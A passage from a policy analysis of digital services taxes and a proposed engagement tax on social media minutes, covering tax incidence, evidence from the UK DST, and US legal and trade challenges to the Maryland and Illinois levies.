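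Shoppers could pay more than the tax itself. On a £13 product in Britain, Amazon might charge a 15% commission of £1.95 and a delivery fee of £2.92. A 2% tax on those fees would be roughly 10p, but the observed price rise was 12–25p. Langenmayr and Muddasani suggest that sellers rounded their prices up, responded to changes in other fees or took the opportunity to charge more.

There is good evidence that the tax caused at least some of the increase. French and Spanish law restricts price changes on new books, and the researchers found no effect on book prices in those countries, though other products became more expensive. The size of the effect is less certain. The 6.8% rise in British fees is more than three times the tax rate, so it probably had other causes too, and the period included Brexit and the pandemic. If Amazon raised its own retail prices to match its competitors, the comparison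 would also understate the effect on shoppers.

### Advertising prices

Amazon's warehouses incur costs for every parcel, whereas showing one more advertisement costs a social media platform very little. This difference matters because a percentage tax on revenue doesn't change the most profitable price of something that costs nothing to supply. EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes* makes a version of this argument, in which large platforms bear most of a digital services tax themselves.

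Suppose a platform can sell 10 − p million advertisements at a price of p cents each. If they cost nothing to supply, profit is highest at 5 cents. A 3% tax on revenue leaves the platform with 97% of it at every price, so 5 cents is still the most profitable price and the platform bears the whole tax. If each advertisement costs 2 cents to supply, the tax raises the most profitable price from 6 cents to about 6.03. The tax is then about 0.18 cents per advertisement, and advertisers pay about a sixth of it through the higher price.

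Facebook's first response to the French DST was consistent with this argument. In 2021, the company told AFP that it had no plans to raise advertising prices in France or Spain for the time being, saying it was waiting for a global agreement on tax. Meta's later surcharges may also be consistent with the argument, as the example of fixed budgets shows, although they seem to contradict it.

The studies of Facebook's advertising prices concern corporate taxes rather than the French DST. *The Taxman Calls. How Does Facebook Answer?* (2017) compared daily advertising prices, by users' country, before and after Facebook changed its accounting in response to Britain's Diverted Profits Tax, which targets profits that multinationals shift abroad. Prices rose substantially after the change, by amounts that varied across countries. Langenmayr and Muddasani cite later work by Lassmann and co-authors,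 who also found that Facebook passed corporate taxes on through advertising prices.

This may happen because a platform can fit only so many advertisements into a feed before users leave. If it keeps less of the profit from British advertisers, it may sell more of that limited space to advertisers elsewhere, which pushes up the price in Britain. Shifting sales abroad would help less against a DST. The French tax, for example, applies to advertisements shown to users in France, so selling the space to a German advertiser wouldn't avoid it. These studies show that a tax on a platform can affect advertising prices, but they don't estimate the effect of a DST.

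### Disagreements over the British tax

The UK government regards its DST as a modest success. The 2025 review found no avoidance or fraud, and attributed most problems to mistakes or differing interpretations of the law. It acknowledged that some companies passed on part of the cost. It also reported that the share of British internet users who use social media rose from 88% in 2019 to 96% in 2024, and that spending on online advertising grew to more than £35 billion.

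The National Audit Office, which checks public spending for Parliament, was also fairly positive about the first year, but its report explains why the lack of known avoidance was weak evidence. HMRC had cut its original forecast by 20% to allow for avoidance, and removed this allowance when it didn't observe any. By September 2022, it hadn't audited the data behind any of the returns. In 2023, a committee of MPs warned that officials were paying too little attention to the tax and failing to scrutinise possible avoidance, as IFC Review reports. The government's later review says HMRC has since opened enquiries where necessary.

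Critics worry more about who pays. The Tax Foundation cited a forecast that consumers would bear 55% of the French tax, businesses selling through the platforms 40% and large digital companies only 5%. Michel's *The Washington Anti-DST Consensus* quotes Langenmayr and Muddasani's finding that shoppers in Britain, France and Spain lost more than their governments gained. That finding covers goods sold through Amazon, so it is weak evidence about social media.

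The government's growth figures are not enough to refute this criticism, and the review concedes that they are inconclusive. The British online advertising market grew by 41% in 2021, so a 2% tax could have reduced spending by a few percent without a visible effect on the total.

The tax's fairness is also disputed. Of the 18 groups that paid in the first year, 13 paid more in DST than in corporation tax. Supporters can take this as evidence that corporation tax was missing these companies. But some businesses told the auditors that the DST taxes the same income twice and is hardest on companies with low margins. In the International Monetary Fund paper *Taxing Cross-Border Services*, Hebous, Crowley and colleagues (2026) prefer broader taxes based on where customers are to narrow ones that cause more distortion.

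### Maryland's stepped rates

Maryland's digital advertising tax looks more like a convex tax, because its rate rises with a company's worldwide revenue. The state has taxed companies' revenue from digital advertising in Maryland since 2022. The last column shows the bill for a company with $50 million of advertising revenue in Maryland.

| Worldwide annual revenue | Rate on Maryland advertising revenue | Tax on $50 million |
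|---|---|---|
| $100 million to $1 billion | 2.5% | $1.25 million |
| Over $1 billion, up to $5 billion | 5% | $2.5 million |
| Over $5 billion, up to $15 billion | 7.5% | $3.75 million |
| Over $15 billion | 10% | $5 million |

Each step creates a notch, because the higher rate applies to all of the company's Maryland advertising revenue. When its worldwide revenue passes $5 billion, the company's tax bill jumps by $1.25 million, even if it earned the last dollar in Japan. Senator Murphy's IRL Act would avoid such a jump at its top rate, which would apply only to revenue above the threshold.

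The notch is small for a company of this size. At a 20% profit margin, another $6.25 million of worldwide revenue would cover the extra tax. Only a company that expected its revenue to be within about $6 million of the $5 billion threshold would have a reason to stay below it, and few companies can predict their revenue that precisely.

The British DST has a similar notch at £500 million of worldwide revenue. A group with £100 million of British revenue owes nothing if its worldwide revenue is just below that threshold and £1.5 million if it is just above. The exemption for the first £25 million of British revenue creates a kink instead, because a group above it pays 2% only on the excess.

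Maryland's tax isn't convex, although its rates rise with a company's worldwide revenue. The bill jumps at each threshold, but between thresholds an extra dollar earned outside Maryland doesn't change it. For a company as large as Meta or Google, which is far above the top threshold of $15 billion, the tax is a flat 10% of Maryland advertising revenue, and the rate is the same for light and heavy use.

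Maryland also tried to control who pays the tax by forbidding companies to add it to customers' bills as a separate charge. A federal appeals court found this provision unconstitutional in 2025. The provision would have had a limited effect, because companies could still have raised their ordinary prices.

### What carries over to an engagement tax

Britain's experience suggests that a small team can collect a tax from a few dozen large platforms, including foreign ones. But revenue is easier to check than minutes, because companies already have to record it for their accounts. The National Audit Office recommended comparing DST returns with other evidence, including contracts and data on a group's British internet traffic. The traffic data would be even more useful for checking reported minutes.

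Companies would also have much more reason to cheat on an engagement tax than on a DST. If a minute earns 1 cent, hiding it from a 2% DST saves 0.02 cents. Under the worked schedule in the section on rates, hiding the last minute of a 240-minute day saves 3.6 cents, or 180 times as much. So the lack of known avoidance under the DST is weak evidence that companies would comply with an engagement tax.

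Pass-through would probably be less of a problem for an engagement tax. A tax meant to make large companies contribute more partly fails when their customers pay it. An engagement tax can still achieve its aim in that case, provided the company loses money on a heavy user's extra minutes. Under the worked schedule, a 2% surcharge borne entirely by advertisers would move the point where the platform stops gaining from extra minutes from 110 minutes to only 111, and a 10% surcharge would move it to 115. It would not move at all if the tax were proportional to revenue per minute.

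DSTs provide little evidence about how platforms would behave near a threshold. Most of the revenue comes from a few very large companies far above the thresholds, and 32 taxpayers are too few to show convincing bunching. Eleven of the 20 groups that HMRC expected to pay in the first year owed nothing, but HMRC attributed most of the shortfalls to the pandemic, so they are weak evidence of avoidance. An engagement tax would apply its threshold to millions of users every day, so an auditor would have far more data to examine for bunching.

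Maryland's design would be a poor model for that threshold. Suppose a law charged 0.1 cents for every minute on a platform whose users averaged more than 60 minutes a day, and nothing otherwise. A platform with 10 million users averaging 61 minutes would owe $610,000 a day. It could avoid the tax by cutting one minute per user, which would cost it $100,000 in advertising revenue. At an average of 90 minutes, the platform would owe $900,000, but cutting the average to 60 would cost it $3 million, so it would pay the tax and leave its feed unchanged.

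A flat tax on revenue gives a platform almost no reason to change its recommender, because longer sessions remain more profitable than shorter ones. So although people spent more time on social media after the DST began, according to the British review, this doesn't show that taxes can't make platforms less engaging.

A DST could affect the product indirectly if the company also had untaxed revenue. Langenmayr and Muddasani discuss theoretical work in which a platform responds to a tax on one group of customers by trying to earn more from another. They checked whether Amazon had raised its Prime subscription price where it faced a DST. The price changed only once, in August 2022, in all five countries at the same time, including Germany.

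None of the studies described here tested whether a DST changed a ranking system. The work on Amazon and Facebook measured fees and prices, while the British reports covered receipts, compliance and overall use. A researcher could compare British and German feeds from before and after April 2020 if a platform had kept the records. A flat 2% tax would be expected to make no difference, so finding none would not be evidence against a tax that made a heavy user's extra minutes unprofitable.

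## Legal and trade limits

A government that collects an engagement tax may later have to refund it. Canada refunded its digital services tax after trade talks with the United States, and in August 2026 a court ordered Maryland to refund its digital advertising tax to three companies.

The limits depend on which government passes the tax. A US state has to satisfy the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech, a federal law against discriminatory internet taxes, and constitutional rules on taxing business done elsewhere. The First Amendment is also the main obstacle for Congress. Other governments are not bound by American speech law, but they risk American tariffs.

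### Taxes on large newspapers

American courts distrust special taxes on publishers because a government can use them to punish critics. In *Grosjean v. American Press* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a Louisiana tax of 2% on the advertising revenue of newspapers that sold more than 20,000 copies a week. Thirteen newspapers owed the tax, and most had opposed Senator Huey Long, who dominated the state's politics. The Court objected that the tax depended on circulation and seemed intended to reduce circulation.

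An engagement tax with a threshold for each user would charge a publisher more when its audience stays longer. It isn't quite a tax on circulation, since a platform with 100 million light users would owe nothing. But the Court would probably also have rejected the newspaper equivalent, which would tax a paper for every reader who spent more than an hour with it.

Such a tax can be unconstitutional even if the state had good motives. In *Minneapolis Star* (1983), the Court considered a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that publications used, which exempted the first $100,000 worth each year. Only 11 publishers owed anything in 1974, and one of them paid about two-thirds of the total. The Court found no sign that Minnesota wanted to punish anyone, but struck the tax down because it singled out the press and fell on only a few publishers. The low rate didn't change the outcome. *Illinois’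 Social Media Tax Is A Modern Stamp Act* (Masnick, 2026) quotes Justice O'Connor's warning that the threat of burdensome taxes "can operate as effectively as a censor".

The best precedent for a state is *Leathers v. Medlock* (1991). Arkansas had extended its general sales tax to cable television but exempted newspapers and magazines. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the tax. About 100 cable systems paid it, and nothing suggested that they shared a point of view. Under *Leathers*, a state may tax some media more heavily than others unless the tax singles out the press, falls on a small group of speakers or depends on content.

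An engagement tax could avoid depending on content, but the other two conditions are harder to meet. A tax on social media alone singles out one medium, and a few companies would pay most of it. In 2025, Minnesota considered taxing platforms by their number of users. LexisNexis' *States Look to Tax Social Media* (2025) reports that the tax would have raised $137 million from the 14 largest platforms. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, told state senators that the bill targeted media companies "based on the size of their readership". A state could reply that platforms aren't the press, although they do distribute other people's speech.

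### Whether minutes are neutral

A tax on minutes charges the same for a sermon, a prank and a campaign speech, so it is content-neutral on its face. US courts also consider why the legislature acted. Preventing lost sleep and helping people with poor self-control are content-neutral reasons, but reducing ragebait or misinformation is not. Popa-Wyatt's levy on exposure to harmful content would target abusive content most directly, but it would be content-based on its face, so courts would apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

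Even a neutral law that burdens speech usually faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. A threshold makes the tax easier to defend because it leaves ordinary use untaxed, but the lack of good evidence on marginal harm makes it harder. Under the worked schedule, a user's 130th minute costs the platform 1.4 cents, and the state couldn't point to a trial that measured the harm from that minute.

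A Colorado law requires platforms to show pop-up warnings, and one of the triggers is an hour's use within 24 hours. Beecher Local's *NetChoice scores legal win in social media warning lawsuit* (2025) reports that a court preliminarily blocked the law. NetChoice objected that the state was forcing companies to speak. A tax wouldn't make them display anything, so the ruling is weak evidence of how a court would treat a tax threshold set in minutes.

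### Whether ranking is protected speech

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms could moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. But the majority explained that, like a newspaper editor, a platform makes expressive choices when it compiles other people's posts into a feed according to its own standards. In a later case against Georgia, NetChoice (2025) cited *Moody* for the rule that governments can't regulate social media "free of the First Amendment's restraints".

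The majority left open whether the same protection covers a feed that responds only to users' behaviour, without any content standards. Justice Barrett suggested that an algorithm that only shows people what it predicts they will like might be treated differently. A recommender that maximises watch time comes close to that description. X's system partly fits it. The system ranks mostly on predicted behaviour, but it also removes spam and violent material, and X's staff choose the weights. A company that says it only gives users what they want would therefore have a weaker claim to be an editor.

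The tax might survive even if the First Amendment fully protects ranking. Florida and Texas restricted what platforms could do with posts, while this tax would let a company rank posts however it liked and would apply to the time users spent on the platform. Platforms would reply that legislators want the tax to change the ranking, which is true. In *Moody*, the majority rejected Texas's aim of achieving a better balance of views. A legislature that wants shorter sessions probably has a stronger case, but the Court hasn't decided whether that aim would justify such a law.

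### Illinois's fee on users

Illinois will start charging social media platforms a monthly fee on 1 January 2027. The table shows the fee brackets from a summary by the accounting firm EY (2026).

| Illinois users in the month | Monthly fee |
|---|---|
| Up to 100,000 | Nothing |
| Over 100,000, up to 500,000 | 10 cents per user |
| Over 500,000, up to 1 million | $40,000 plus 25 cents for each user above 500,000 |
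| Over 1 million | $165,000 plus 50 cents for each user above 1 million |

A platform with 5 million Illinois users would owe about $2.2 million a month. The state expects to raise $200 million a year, according to WTTW News' *Tech Group Sues Illinois Over Social Media, Digital Ad Taxes* (2026).

This is the closest enacted law to a convex engagement tax, because it charges for use rather than revenue and its marginal rate rises from zero to 50 cents. Its stated purpose is also similar. The Independent's *This state might start charging a social media fee* quotes the governor's office blaming companies for "creating addictive algorithms" and leaving the public to pay for the harm. Since January 2026, Chicago has had a simpler version that charges a single rate of 50 cents a month for each user above 100,000.

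Whether the Illinois fee is even convex depends on the interpretation of its first bracket. If the 10 cents applies to every user, a platform with 500,000 users owes $50,000, and gaining one more user cuts its bill to about $40,000. The $40,000 is consistent with the 10-cent rate only if the first 100,000 users are free, as they were in the original proposal that The Independent describes.

The larger difference from an engagement tax is that Illinois charges platforms per user rather than per minute, so the fee gives them no reason to shorten sessions. A very large platform pays 50 cents a month for someone who uses it four hours a day, compared with $97.20 for 30 days under the worked schedule.

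Critics also object to the drafting. Masnick quotes a Washington Post editorial which points out that the law doesn't properly define an "Illinois user", so it might include a traveller changing planes at O'Hare airport. The law's definition of a platform might cover hiking apps and dating services. The Tax Foundation asks exactly what the state is taxing. Mistakes could be expensive, because a platform that doesn't pay owes a monthly penalty equal to the whole unpaid fee. An engagement tax would also have to define a user and a platform, as well as what counts as a minute of engagement.

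On 11 September 2026, NetChoice filed separate suits in Cook County against the fee and Illinois's new 10% tax on targeted advertising. Both suits rely on the First Amendment and the federal ban on discriminatory internet taxes, according to *Illinois ‘social media tax’ unconstitutional, illegal, lawsuit says* (Bilyk, 2026). As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on either. NetChoice's suit against Chicago, filed in March, was also pending in September, and the city was setting aside the revenue from its tax. *Maryland ruling may impact new Illinois taxes* (Talamonti, 2026) reports that Republican legislators in Illinois have filed bills to repeal the fee.

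Masnick thinks the governor has helped the challengers by talking about protecting children from big technology companies, since this suggests that the state wants to punish one medium for its editorial choices. This is a problem for any Pigouvian tax, because a legislature has to name a harm to justify the rate. But a legislature can name a harm without attacking a viewpoint, and a state that gave no reason would find intermediate scrutiny even harder to satisfy.

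### The rulings against Maryland

Maryland has lost twice, first over its ban on adding the tax to customers' bills as a separate charge. In *Chamber of Commerce of the United States v. Brooke Lierman*, a federal appeals court held that the ban violated the First Amendment (Richardson, 2025). The court found that the ban restricted what companies told their customers, not what they charged, and shielded the state from blame for higher prices.

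An engagement tax doesn't need such a ban. As the previous section showed, a surcharge on advertisers barely changes the point at which extra minutes stop being profitable.

The second defeat was much broader. On 14 August 2026, the Maryland Tax Court ruled for Apple, Google and the streaming service Peacock in three cases, which Alston & Bird's *Maryland Tax Court Invalidates Digital Advertising Gross Revenues Tax* (2026) summarises. The court found that:

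- the tax discriminated against online advertising, which federal law forbids
- basing the rate on worldwide revenue violated the Constitution's Commerce Clause, because the rate didn't reflect activity in Maryland
- for much the same reason, the tax violated the Due Process Clause by reaching value earned outside the state
- the exemption for news media violated the First Amendment, because it required officials to judge content using undefined terms such as "news"

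*Maryland Fight for Digital Ad Tax is Not Over—Yet* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that Maryland is appealing the ruling. The ruling doesn't bind courts in other states.

An engagement tax could avoid the problem with worldwide revenue by counting only minutes spent in the state and basing the rate on each user's minutes. *Ad Infinitum* (Megally, Wingfield and Enriquez, 2026), a law firm's advice to companies, argues that taxes per user have similar defects, because platforms can't separate their users by place and rising tiers penalise platforms for their national size. Separating users by place is a real difficulty when they travel. The objection to tiers doesn't seem to apply to Illinois, whose tiers count only Illinois users.

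### What counts as similar offline

The federal law in the Maryland case is the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which Congress passed as a temporary measure in 1998 and made permanent in 2016. It bars states and cities from taxing something sold online unless they generally tax similar things sold by other means. Whether the act allows an engagement tax therefore depends on what a court considers similar to a social media feed.

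The Maryland court compared the purposes of digital and traditional advertisements. It reasoned that both are meant to make an impression that leads to a sale, so the state couldn't tax only the digital ones. Other courts have compared how people use a service. Megally and colleagues cite an Illinois appeals court that upheld Chicago's tax on streaming in 2019. The challengers had compared streaming to coin-operated amusements, but the court found them different because people stream at home on their own devices and use the amusements in public places. A Washington court likewise found that a searchable digital library wasn't similar to research by human analysts.

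If a court compared the services' purposes, it might decide that a feed and a television channel both hold people's attention and sell it to advertisers, which would make a tax on feeds alone illegal. If it compared how the services work, it might find that nothing offline chooses each item for each viewer based on that person's past behaviour.

The law firm Akerman, quoted in Capitol Fax's *Big Tech sues over Chicago social media tax* (2026), sees a risk for Chicago's social media tax because social media has no physical equivalent. The city had defended its streaming tax by pointing to sales taxes on the same content in physical form. But the wording of the Act suggests that the lack of an equivalent helps the city, since a tax can't discriminate against an online service if nothing offline is similar.

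To satisfy the Act, a state should stress that the recommender makes social media different from television. But the more the tax depends on how a platform ranks posts, the more easily the platform can invoke *Moody*. Calling the tax a "fee", as Illinois does, may not take it outside the Act. Megally and colleagues say that no court has tested this.

### The threat of tariffs

On 26 June 2026, President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposed a digital services tax on American companies. He added that the tariff would override existing trade deals (Hutchinson, 2026, *Trump threatens tariffs over EU digital taxes*).

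The European taxes described in the previous section remained in force despite the threat until at least late 2026, although Britain signalled in August that it might reconsider its own.

A tax on minutes would be easier to defend against the charge that it singles out American firms. The US Trade Representative found in 2019 that the French tax discriminated against them, partly because of the services it covered and its revenue thresholds. A tax on minutes could apply the same per-user threshold to every service, wherever its owner is based.

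The convex tax might also fall on different companies than a flat revenue tax would. Suppose an American app has 10 million users who each spend 90 minutes a day, and a Chinese app has 5 million who each spend 150. If both earn 1 cent a minute, the American company would pay 55% of a flat revenue tax but only 18% of the convex tax under the worked schedule. If the daily minutes were swapped, the American company would pay most of the convex tax. Most of the largest platforms outside China are American, so American firms would probably still pay most of the tax.

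Neutral drafting may not be enough to avoid the threatened tariff. The president didn't set out a test for discrimination that a finance ministry could design a tax to pass. The tariff also doesn't depend on the size of the tax, so a country couldn't reduce the penalty by choosing a low rate. Regulation isn't clearly safer. Hutchinson notes that the White House has also warned European regulators of possible action.

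### Designing the tax to reduce these risks

| Design choice | Risk it lowers | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt no category of content, including news and education | A finding that the tax depends on content | An online course costs as much as a run of prank clips |
| Include television and games | A finding that the tax singles out social media | Many less harmful minutes become taxable |
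| Have no minimum company size | A finding that the tax targets a few speakers or American firms | Little or none, but small forums have to count minutes |
| Count only local minutes and ignore worldwide revenue | A finding that a state is taxing activity elsewhere | Errors for travellers and people who hide their location |
| Base rates on harm instead of revenue per minute | Resemblance to a digital services tax | The authority has to estimate the harm curve |

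Of these choices, including television probably reduces the tax's benefit the most. The earlier example of imperfect tax bases had four equally common kinds of minutes, and a tax of 2 cents on each minute after the first hour achieved 80% of the possible gain over no tax. Suppose television adds two more kinds of harmless minutes, one before the first hour is up and one after. If the law exempts television, the tax still achieves 80% of the possible gain. If the law must tax television minutes after the first hour at the same rate as the others, the best rate falls to 1.33 cents and the tax achieves only 53%.

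Taxing television this way would also be hard to administer, because a set with an aerial does not record how long each person watches. A state might have to charge broadcasters on estimated viewing, and then it could not raise the rate as an individual viewer watched more.

Congress could leave television out of the tax without breaching the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which restricts only states and cities. A federal tax, such as the one in Senator Murphy's bill, would still have to survive a challenge based on the newspaper cases. It would also apply nationwide from the start, so lawmakers couldn't first test the threshold and rates in one state and correct them.
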